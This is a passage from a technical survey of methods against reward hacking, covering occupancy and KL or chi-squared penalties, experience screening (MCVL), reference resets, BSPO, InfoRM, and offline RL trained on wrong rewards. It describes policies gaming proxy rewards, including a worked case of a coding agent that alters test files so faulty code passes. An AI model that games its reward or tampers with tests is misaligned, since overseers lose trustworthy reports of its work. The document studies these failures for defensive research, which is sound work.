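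More importantly, the test ranks three fixed policies and never trains one with the penalty. Training could find a fourth policy that scores higher than all three. In the infeasible traffic case above, Theorem 5.1 gives a weight of 0.77, at which the reference policy ranks first of the three. A policy that spends 70% of its time in free traffic, 19% in congestion and 11% with the ramp blocked has a proxy gain of 0.64 and a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 0.80, so it scores 0.02 higher than the reference policy at the same weight. Its true return is also higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.48, so the penalty still allows an improvement here even though it fails to select the good policy.

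With KL as the distance, small improvements are even easier to find. For a small step towards the good policy, the penalty shrinks with the square of the step, while the proxy gain shrinks only in proportion to the step. A small enough step therefore always scores higher than not moving, even if moving all the way to the good policy does not.

The test can also make the penalty look more effective than it is. A weight that ranks the good policy above one hack may still rank another hack first. The test also does not measure how much true reward a designer loses when no weight works. The loss is small if the reference policy is nearly as good as the good policy. In three robot simulators, Opryshko and colleagues found that policies that stopped learning after pretraining performed much worse than policies trained on the true reward, but the researchers did not run the feasibility test there.

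### Why tomato watering gave opposite results

ORPO more than closed the gap in its tomato gridworld, but Opryshko and colleagues found a workable weight for Tomato Watering in at most 30% of seeds. Both environments are based on the same gridworld, but their reference policies are very different.

A policy can improve on ORPO's reference policy by no longer making 10% of its moves at random. This raises the probability of the preferred action from at least 0.9 to 1, so the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices is at most 0.105 per step, and the robot stays among the tomatoes. The improvement is therefore large relative to the policy's distance from the reference.

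Opryshko and colleagues instead used a reference policy from the variant without the bucket and applied the same kind of randomness to all three policies. The good policy therefore could not gain reward by removing randomness and had to water differently, which moves it farther from the reference policy for each unit of extra reward.

The two papers also defined success differently. ORPO succeeded if its trained policy, whatever it turned out to be, had a higher true reward than the reference policy. The feasibility test required one particular policy, trained on the true reward, to rank above both of the others. The layouts, discount factors and training algorithms differed too, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the disagreement comes from the reference policy alone. Testing ORPO with the pretrained reference policies would help settle this.

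### Screening experience instead of limiting behaviour

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which selects the experiences a policy may learn from instead of penalizing distance from a reference policy. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.

The agent first trains a reward model and a value function, which estimates future reward, on data that contain no hacking. When the reward for a new experience differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains both for the same number of updates, usually 5,000 in the gridworlds, but includes the new experience in only one copy's training data. It then runs both policies in a simulator and scores them with the current reward model and value function. If the copy trained on the new experience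 scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode.

For example, the first time an agent in Box Moving collects the spurious bonus, a copy of the agent learns from that experience, then keeps collecting the bonus and stops pushing the box up. The reward model was never trained on the bonus, so it gives the copy a low score. A single training update would change the policy too little to reveal the problem. By the time ordinary training had changed the policy enough, the value function would already have learned to favour the hack. Forecasting with the copy reveals the change before the real agent learns from the experience.

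Opryshko and colleagues tested this in the four gridworlds and in three simulated robots with faults added to their rewards. One robot arm, for example, could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region. Ordinary training led to reward hacking. In all seven tasks, with ten seeds each, MCVL achieved about as much true reward as training directly on the true reward. MCVL therefore avoided most of the performance cost, at least in these small environments.

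Much of the benefit came from the hack-free data. When the researchers froze the reward model after pretraining and trained policies on its predictions, without screening anything, the policies still matched the true reward of those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, nine of the frozen model's ten seeds did worse than the worst seed trained on the true reward. The comparison in Tomato Watering was unfair because MCVL had a simulator that showed which tomatoes were really wet, and it needed that simulator to prevent the hack.

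Hack-free data can be hard to get. In the gridworlds, the designers removed the hack from the environment, which requires knowing about it in advance. Random behaviour was enough for the robots, because their hacks needed combinations of speed and posture that random movements rarely produce. In Box Moving, MCVL without pretraining hacked just as ordinary training did, but 300 training steps in the safe variant prevented hacking in every seed.

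The method guarantees that accepting an experience lowers the forecast policy's true return by at most $2\epsilon$, under the strong assumption that the scores of both copies are within $\epsilon$ of their true returns. With the usual gridworld settings, a discount factor of 0.95 and forecasts 30 steps long, $\epsilon$ is at most about 15.7 times the largest error in the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error in the value function. If those errors are 0.1 and 1, the guarantee allows a loss of about 3.6, out of a highest possible return of 20. This limit applies to each accepted experience separately, so losses could add up. The largest reward error counts toward the limit even if it occurs in a state that the hack-free data never covered.

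MCVL can also miss reward hacking in the cases where occupancy penalties work best. It runs a check only when a reward differs from what a model trained on the proxy predicts. In the insulin task, a model trained on ordinary treatment would learn that smaller doses cost less. It would then correctly predict the reward for underdosing, so MCVL would probably never run a check. Even if it did, the cheaper treatment would score higher. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, giving the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collects boosts instead of following the course. An occupancy penalty can still discourage underdosing, because the patient's glucose reaches unfamiliar levels.

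Other changes made detection less reliable. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only the appearance of Absent Supervisor, but it made the reward model's predictions less accurate, and MCVL missed more hacks. When forecasts were too short, a hack with an immediate reward sometimes scored higher than good behaviour that had to pass through low-reward states first.

The repeated copying and training also take time. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. In the case with the largest slowdown, training time rose from 65 minutes to 272.

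### Improving the reference policy and the comparison

A designer who keeps the occupancy penalty can lose less task performance by choosing a reference policy that already shows more of the desired behaviour. This shortens the distance to good policies and raises the true return that the guarantee protects. The new reference policy need not show the desired behaviour most of the time. If the designer mixes the old reference policy with expert demonstrations, following the expert in 10% of episodes, the expert's density ratio relative to the mixture is at most 10 everywhere. Its $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is therefore at most 3, however unusual the expert's behaviour was under the old reference policy. The mixture must still be trustworthy, and the designer has to measure how well the proxy correlates with the true reward on the mixture's behaviour.

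A designer can also leave harmless differences out of the comparison. In the pandemic task, the best penalty on states alone closed 21% of the gap, compared with 11% for the best penalty on state-action pairs. But the traffic results showed that leaving out actions can hurt performance when the rewards depend on them.

A pessimistic reward model is another option, since it can lower the reward only where an overestimate seems likely. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared language models trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty gave much better results with an ordinary reward model, but with a pessimistic one, training without the penalty produced good policies that had a large KL divergence from the reference policy. A penalty strong enough to protect an ordinary reward model might therefore prevent training from reaching some good policies.

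### Moving the reference policy during training

The reference policy can also change during training. A reference reset makes the current policy the new reference, which returns the penalty to zero. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied resets in language-model training, partly because a fixed KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn.

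In theory, resetting only weakens the penalty. If a policy can produce any distribution of behaviour, each phase of training under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ applies the same factor, proportional to $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, to the current reference probabilities. After $k$ phases the result is

$$\mu_k(s,a)\;\propto\;\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{k\tilde R(s,a)/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for the original reference with weight $\beta/k$. Ackermann and colleagues obtain the same equivalence, but in their experiments resets led to higher true reward than a lower weight did. They attribute the difference to the path that training takes, because resets favour policies whose reward changes little under small changes to the model, and they find that the reward model is more accurate there.

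The equivalence still shows how resets can undo the protection. The next table shows the effect of repeated resets in the three-state traffic example, with the original proxy and $\beta=1$, assuming the policy can reach any mixture of the states.

| Phases completed | Free | Congested | Blocked | Correlation under the current policy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
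| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.49 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.94 | 0.34 |

Early phases mostly replace congestion with free traffic, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once little congestion remains, the main way to raise the proxy is to block the ramp. After five phases, the true return is below that of the original reference policy, so the policy is reward hacking. No single phase increases the time with the ramp blocked by more than a factor of 2.3, but together they increase it by a factor of 16. A cap on the density ratio compounds in the same way, so a cap of 10 in each of three phases permits a total ratio of 1,000.

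Theorem 5.1 can apply to every phase, but it only compares the new policy with the one that began that phase. If the proxy has a known positive correlation with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and the designer sets the chi-squared weight based on that correlation, a policy that maximises the bound has at least as much true return as the starting policy. If this holds in every phase, the final policy has at least as much true return as the original reference. A designer who kept using the initial correlation of 0.78 would not have this guarantee after the first reset.

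The correlation also indicates when to stop. Under the idealised KL training in the table, the rate at which true return changes as the penalty weakens equals the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. True return therefore peaks when their correlation reaches zero, which happens after two phases in this example. To detect that point, people would have to rate samples of the new policy's behaviour at each reset. Those ratings could also help retrain the proxy. Retraining is an older remedy for reward hacking, and Ackermann and colleagues describe it as potentially costly.

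## Experiments and practice with language models

No formula measures the true quality of an answer in English, so experiments with language models use a substitute for the true reward, usually a larger reward model or a commercial chat model acting as judge. The standard KL penalty is a stronger baseline for language models than in the simulators, because for text a KL penalty on actions is already an occupancy penalty. Researchers have therefore tried other divergences, or compared something other than the probabilities of the text.

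### A small reward model as the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared with KL on single responses to prompts. The reference policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on example responses. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, trained on AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset. A Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward.

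Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a similar substitution in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model replaces human raters, which makes it easy to track the supposed true reward throughout training. They found that larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced hacking, but designers often lack the resources for either.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger reward model, and training on the proxy alone lowered the score to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this drop and improved slightly on the reference policy. At the best weight for each penalty, the median score of five runs was 16.81 with KL (standard deviation 0.27) and 16.94 with chi-squared (standard deviation 0.07).

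The gap of 0.13 between them is only half the standard deviation of the KL runs. At the heaviest weight, where a policy can barely move from the reference, policies trained with the two penalties scored 16.25 and 16.13, although a policy that stayed at the reference should score 16.37. Errors in training or evaluation can evidently shift a score by as much as the gap.

The results across all nine weights are better evidence for chi-squared.

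| Penalty weight | Chi-squared, median score | KL, median score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy at five weights spanning a hundredfold range, while those trained with the KL penalty did so at only two weights, which differ by a factor of about three. A designer who had to guess the weight would therefore be more likely to succeed with chi-squared. Setting the weight too high did little harm with either penalty, unlike in the insulin task, where a heavy penalty made the patient worse off. One likely reason is that the density ratio can be computed from the probabilities a language model assigns to its own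 text, without a discriminator.

As a second check, Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose between each trained model's responses and the reference policy's. The trained model won 52.8% of comparisons in the median chi-squared run and 51.5% in the median KL run. The five chi-squared runs all fell between 52% and 54%. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them had hacked the proxy.

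The larger reward model's scores barely reflected that failure. The five scores have a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can be below about 16.0. If the two checks used the same runs, the hacked model scored within 0.4 points of the reference policy on the "true" reward, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the reference policy's responses 88% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that enough training could hack the larger reward model, so they report no policy trained on it directly. The max-min method's language-model results rely on the same kind of stand-in for the true reward.

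### Which KL the experiment penalised

The experiment may also understate what the usual KL penalty can do. RLHF normally subtracts the log ratio from the reward. According to their appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss. With $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for a sampled response $y$, the terms were

$$\text{KL: }\lambda\Big(\log u+\frac1u-1\Big),\qquad \text{chi-squared: }\lambda\Big(u+\frac1u-2\Big).$$

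Averaged over the trained model's responses, $1/u$ equals 1, so the terms do average to the KL and chi-squared divergences. But training follows the slope of the loss. If the responses come from the current model, the average slope of the KL term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(1-\frac1u\Big)\nabla\log\pi\Big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

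The 1 drops out because probabilities sum to one, which leaves the slope of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one.

The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for reward hacking. Suppose a model gives one nonsensical response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, which would write that response with probability $e^{-100}$. The usual KL divergence is about 49. The reversed one is only about 0.69, and it would stay near that value even if the reference policy were less likely to write the nonsense, because it mainly measures how much probability ordinary responses have lost.

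The same calculation for the chi-squared term gives half the slope of the ordinary chi-squared divergence plus the slope of the reversed KL. So the experiment, as described, compares reversed KL with a combination of reversed KL and chi-squared. This holds only approximately because PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates. Some of chi-squared's wider range of workable weights may come from keeping the log ratio outside the reward, and a run with it inside would show how much.

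### Chi-squared without a reward model

Huang and colleagues compared χPO, their chi-squared variant of DPO, with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data that Stiennon and colleagues had used. They varied the penalty weight and the number of passes over the data. Neither method trains a separate reward model, so the sign of overoptimisation is a win rate that falls as training continues or as the penalty weakens.

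χPO had the higher average win rate at every setting. With a weight of 0.05 and one pass, the difference was not significant, but it grew with further passes. At a weight of 0.005, DPO broke down completely and χPO did not.

At equal weights, χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL, so a stronger penalty could explain part of its advantage at a given setting. It can't explain all of it, because χPO led at every setting, so its best result was also better. The size of that difference is less certain, and Huang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

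### Keeping to text the reward model has seen

KL and chi-squared penalties measure distance from the policy that training started with. But a reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, which may differ from the ones the starting policy tends to produce. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's training data as the reference instead.

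Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) gives the reward model a second output. Besides scoring a response, the model predicts which token would come next in text like the reward training data. BSPO treats a token as supported if its predicted probability is above 0.0001. During reinforcement learning, a value function uses each partial response to estimate the finished response's score. When the policy picks an unsupported token, BSPO replaces this estimate with a constant below any possible score, −15 in the main experiments.

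The value of a supported token depends on what is likely to follow it, so supported tokens that tend to lead to unsupported text also lose value. The policy therefore learns to avoid them as well as the unsupported tokens themselves. Once the policy stops using unsupported tokens, the replacement has no further effect, so unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't limit improvement among supported responses.

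Dai and colleagues first checked whether support predicts where the proxy reward model fails. They paired responses generated during ordinary training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. In three runs, the proxy picked the same winner as a larger gold model in 72% to 76% of pairs when the response from training was supported, but only 58% to 62% when it was not. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses rose as training continued.

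In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 0.77, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with unpenalised training, a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward, and two ways of combining four reward models. BSPO reached the highest gold score at all three proxy sizes, and its score kept rising during training, while most of the other methods led to reward hacking. Its gold score also kept rising at KL distances where the scores of runs with a KL penalty had already begun to fall. The paper shows the KL comparison only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

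Dai and colleagues also report a test in which GPT-4o replaced the gold model and compared responses from different stages of training. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players. The starting model's rating was 1178.

| Method | Halfway through training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1182 | 1164 |
| Lowest score from an ensemble of reward models | 1202 | 1195 |
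| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

At the end, BSPO won 62% of comparisons against the starting model and 57% against the ensemble method. The unpenalised policy won only 47% against the starting model, so by this judge's standard it was reward hacking. This test did not include a KL penalty.

BSPO enforces the condition that Theorem 5.1 assumes, that the policy stays within the support, but leaves out the theorem's penalty, so its guarantee is different. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version improves at every step until it reaches the policy that the reward model rates highest among those using only supported tokens. The reward model still picked the wrong winner in about a quarter of the supported pairs, and nothing in BSPO discourages a policy from exploiting those mistakes.

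A token-by-token rule can also miss strange text. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.001, each one passes the test, although the whole response has a probability of only $10^{-300}$ under the training data distribution. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked, but learning was slower at values ten times higher or lower than that range. Dai and colleagues add that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no response that the reward model can score reliably.

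### Distance inside the reward model

A KL penalty on text applies to every change in wording. If a model learns to say the same thing in shorter sentences, the penalty increases because the probabilities of many tokens change. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the change in a reward model's internal representation, where differences in wording that don't affect preferences should largely disappear.

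Their reward model, InfoRM, works in two stages. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a short list of numbers, and a small network computes the reward from that list alone. Training rewards the model for predicting people's preferences and charges it for any other information that the list retains. If $S$ is the list, $X$ the text and $Y$ the recorded preference, the objective is

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

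where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Miao and colleagues then encode a sample of the reference policy's responses and calculate the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting lists. Their penalty, called IBL, subtracts a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}$$

from the reward of each new response with list $s$. This distance counts in standard deviations. If one number in the list usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a change of 0.5 adds half a standard deviation in the first case and five in the second.

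They compared IBL with a KL penalty on four open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using InfoRM as the reward model with both methods. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the win rate of the IBL version for Llama 2, counting each tie as half a win.

| Test prompts | IBL against no penalty | IBL against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 50.5% | 61.0% |
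| Harmlessness (Anthropic) | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 61.6% | 52.1% |

IBL's advantage over the KL penalty was larger on the prompts where its advantage over training without a penalty was smaller. On the helpfulness and general prompts, InfoRM showed no visible hacking even without a penalty, so IBL had little to fix. It still beat the KL penalty easily, which suggests that KL was holding back useful learning. On the harmlessness and safety prompts, where some hacking remained, IBL clearly improved on training without a penalty, and KL did almost as well as IBL. The other three models show the same contrast. Across all four models, IBL's win rate against KL was 67% to 73% on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and 52% to 53% on its harmlessness prompts.

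*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* had found a similar contrast. In late 2025, Miao and colleagues still described KL as the mainstream choice for RLHF. Dai and colleagues' published BSPO algorithm keeps an optional KL term alongside its own rule.

IBL's advantage over training without a penalty also shrank when Miao and colleagues made hacking less likely. In one test on Llama 2, they trained on two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, instead of equal numbers. IBL's win rate on harmlessness prompts against the model trained without a penalty fell from 61.5% to 54%.

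Without a gold reward model, Miao and colleagues measured hacking in three ways. They tracked whether GPT-4's preferences shifted away from the trained model during training. They asked GPT-4 to flag responses with known symptoms of hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. They also counted the responses whose Mahalanobis distance was above a threshold that fewer than 1% of the reference policy's responses should exceed.

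The count of outliers rose sharply when ordinary training began to produce reward hacking, and most of the flagged responses were outliers. The count is therefore useful for monitoring policies trained without IBL. It is nearly circular as evidence that IBL works, because IBL trains the policy to reduce the same distance that the count uses. GPT-4's judgments are more independent, though a hack that GPT-4 judges to be good would pass both of its checks.

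The IBL formula scores each response separately by its distance from an average, although Miao and colleagues call it a distribution-level penalty. A policy that gave only responses exactly at the average would incur no penalty, while the reference policy would incur one because its responses are spread around the average. A heavy IBL penalty therefore pushes a policy towards responses more typical than the reference policy's own, whereas a heavy KL or chi-squared penalty would return it to the reference policy.

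The IBL penalty also grows less with large departures than Theorem 5.1 would require. If the reference policy's lists follow a normal distribution and training shifts all of them by a distance of 3 without changing their spread, the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 90, while the IBL penalty rises by at most 3 times its weight.

The theorem would apply to a chi-squared penalty on these lists only if the true reward depended only on them. But InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict recorded preferences. If the raters never checked facts, for example, the representation could leave out accuracy, and a policy could then become less accurate without increasing the penalty.

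### Agents that change files

Considering more than the wording of a language model's output matters even more when the model uses tools over many steps, because a KL penalty on tokens applies to the steps a coding agent takes as well as to the files it produces.

In an invented but plausible case, a coding agent earns a proxy reward of 1 if a set of tests passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the code is correct. The reference policy writes correct code 49.9% of the time. Once in 1,000 tasks, it changes the test file so that faulty code passes. Further training could produce either of two new agents.

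| Outcome | Proxy | True | Reference policy | Agent that plans | Agent that alters tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, tests pass | 1 | 1 | 0.499 | 0.600 | 0.499 |
| Faulty code, tests fail | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 0.301 |
| Faulty code, altered tests pass | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.200 |

The planning agent writes a plan before each edit. Its text differs from the reference policy's by an average of 0.02 nats per token, or 100 nats over a 5,000-token transcript. The other agent writes exactly like the reference policy except that it alters the tests more often, so its total difference is only 0.9 nats.

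| | Agent that plans | Agent that alters tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.101 | 0.199 |
| Gain in true reward | 0.101 | 0 |
| KL over transcripts | 100 | 0.9 |
| $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ over the three outcomes | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| Penalty from Theorem 5.1 on outcomes | 0.006 | 0.199 |

No weight on the transcript KL can make the planning agent score higher than the hacking agent, because the hacking agent has both the higher proxy reward and the smaller divergence. Chi-squared over transcripts does worse, because it is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, which exceeds $10^{43}$ for the planning agent.

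The ranking is reversed over the three outcomes. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.998 under the reference policy, so Theorem 5.1 gives a penalty weight of 0.032. At that weight, the penalty cancels the hacking agent's entire proxy gain, while the planning agent keeps nearly all of its proxy gain.

This works because the table separates passes obtained by altering the tests from genuine ones. If the designers recorded only whether the tests passed, the penalty would be the same for both. The designers have to include the test file in what they compare, but they don't need to know in advance that altering tests is bad.

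A real software project, however, has far more than three possible outcomes, and almost every finished version is new. A discriminator that read all the files could tell two agents apart by their comments or variable names, so the penalty would again fall on harmless differences. InfoRM could help by learning which differences matter, but only if the people who compared the finished projects had noticed the altered tests.

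Rare events also make the penalty hard to estimate. In 1,000 runs of the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that no test file changes, and each run can take thousands of tokens and many calls to outside tools. The designers could reduce this problem by checking directly for changes to protected files, but this would work only for files they had already thought to protect.

The experiments by Laidlaw, Huang, Dai and Miao and their colleagues all score single responses, without tools. They provide separate evidence for chi-squared penalties, limits on support and comparisons of meaning. So far, the evidence for comparing the states an agent leaves behind, instead of the text it writes along the way, comes from calculations like this one and from the simulator results.

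## Evidence from offline learning and robotics

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning and robotics also keep policies close to recorded behaviour, though seldom to prevent reward hacking. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, without any trial and error, and the main danger is missing data. If the recordings never show a robot leaping, the network's estimate of a leap's value is a guess. Training steers the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values, so it tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated.

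Reward hacking also happens because training steers the policy toward errors, but those errors are in the reward itself, so more data do not remove them. Recordings of leaps would correct the robot's estimate, but a reward for average speed really is higher when a car parks on a ramp, so recordings of parked cars would not correct it.

Despite this difference, some offline methods use a penalty of the same form as ORPO's. *FairDICE* (2025) describes the approach as choosing the occupancy measure $d$ that maximises

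$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D),$$

where $d_D$ is the distribution of the recorded data. ORPO has the reference policy's occupancy measure in place of $d_D$. But offline researchers normally train on the true reward, so their usual results cannot show whether such a penalty protects against a wrong one.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced each recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, and the main experiments used five algorithms on simulated running robots and robot arms.

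The table shows results for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, meaning it assumes the worst about behaviour the data do not cover. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random movement and 100 to an expert. Each score for a trained policy is averaged over ten runs.

| Robot and source of the recordings | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
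|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first three rows, agents trained on a useless or reversed reward did much better than the behaviour they learned from. On the medium hopper data, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

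The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, so negating the reward makes every good step count against it. If each upright step gives a reward of -1 and the discount factor is 0.99, staying upright forever gives a total discounted reward of -100, whereas falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. An agent that learned by trial and error would fall over as soon as it could.

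Li and colleagues removed the final step of every hopper and walker run that ended in a fall, so the data contained no falls. ATAC's settings let the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour drop as low as −200, which is worse than the −100 from staying upright, so the agent stays upright. With the negated reward on the medium hopper data, it lasted an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the runs in the data.

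Removing the falls also explains part of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards in some of the headline comparisons. On the random hopper data, ATAC with the true reward scored 5.6 with the falls included and 18.8 without them. The table gives the second score, which is the fairer comparison.

### What the data contribute

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the return under whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the support of the data, even if nobody specified that constraint. The proof relies on such an algorithm doing nearly as well as possible under every reward that matches the given one on the data, however bad that reward is elsewhere. One of those rewards heavily penalises leaving the data, so doing well under it requires the algorithm to mostly stay within the data.

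The support constraint makes the reward unimportant if every policy that stays within the data is good. Li and colleagues define data as having a positive bias of $1/\epsilon$ if, for every wrong reward in some class, a policy that solves the constrained problem under that reward falls short of the best true return by at most $\epsilon$. Their theorem also assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do.

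Theorem 5.1, the guarantee for correlated proxies, does not apply to a negated reward, because its correlation with the true reward is −1. All the protection in the hopper example comes from the data.

The way people record data can also carry information about the task. Li and colleagues collected 110 runs of each of 15 robot-arm tasks, ten from a competent scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added. Failed runs timed out after 500 steps, while successful runs ended with a signal that the goal had been reached. The algorithm treats reaching the goal as a state that can last forever, so success keeps the agent within the data longer than failure does. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, while imitation succeeded in 58%.

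Li and colleagues had added the success signal themselves. In the original benchmark, all runs last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say its data generally have no such bias.

### When the effect disappears

The last two rows of the table show where wrong rewards do harm. A half-cheetah cannot end an episode by falling, so all its runs have the same length. Its mixed data include mediocre and expert running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either. With wrong rewards, ATAC scored 41 to 46, well below the average score in the data.

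The hopper data from many policies also allow several ways to stay upright. With the negated reward, the agent was still safe in the sense that it stayed upright, for 910 steps on average, but it scored only 48, about half its score with the true reward. Li and colleagues conclude that a larger and more varied data set can make an agent more sensitive to a bad reward.

The amount of pessimism should matter too, although these experiments do not isolate its effect. CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on the medium walker data with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. With the falls removed, it scored 2.1 even with the true reward, so the missing falls are enough to explain the drop, whether or not the wrong reward contributed.

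Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, which a designer with only a wrong reward could not do. For each data set and each wrong reward, they tried up to four settings, with two training runs per setting on the running tasks, and kept the best setting. They then reported results from ten new runs, which kept lucky tuning runs out of the reported scores. In one case, a second pessimistic algorithm averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs and only 58.8 in the new ones.

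A smaller experiment more closely resembles reward hacking, because the reward was correct about the task but left out a safety cost. Li and colleagues took 16 data sets from a safety benchmark, deleted every step that had incurred a cost, and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC met the cost limit in nine tasks, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which had access to the cost, met it in seven. But in the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit. The method also requires someone to label the unsafe steps in the data. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

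### Separating the reward's contribution from the reference policy's

Li and colleagues recommend routinely training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as a control. If an algorithm scores equally well when trained with zero reward, its score is not evidence that it can maximise a reward.

The same control would help in judging occupancy penalties, but it should give a different result. A limit on support lets a policy move freely among recorded states, which is how the hopper improved so much with no reward. Under an exact occupancy penalty with zero reward, the reference policy is optimal, so there is no room for improvement. Any gain over the reference policy must then come from the proxy or from imperfect training.

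A very heavy penalty has nearly the same effect as a zero reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues' runs at the heaviest weights approximate a zero-reward control. Judging by these runs, most of the quality in their language-model experiment came from the reference policy, and the proxy added a small gain. In the insulin task, the estimated penalty did not even preserve the reference policy's safety.

Training on a negated proxy would be a harder test. It would show how much damage a policy can do under a given penalty weight when the reward favors the wrong behavior.

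### Limits on actions and limits on states

Most offline methods constrain the policy's actions. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) defines the general form of this constraint as a divergence, measured at each state, between the learned policy's action choices and those of the policy that produced the data. *LASER*, a method from October 2026, still constrains the policy to actions within the data's support.

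A gridworld in Li and colleagues' paper shows why limiting a policy to recorded actions may not be enough. An agent has to reach a key without touching lava, and recorded runs that touched lava stopped there. The recordings therefore include the step into the lava, and a policy that imitates them fails. A pessimistic algorithm that plans ahead avoids the lava because no recording continues beyond it. This algorithm solved the task with all three wrong rewards.

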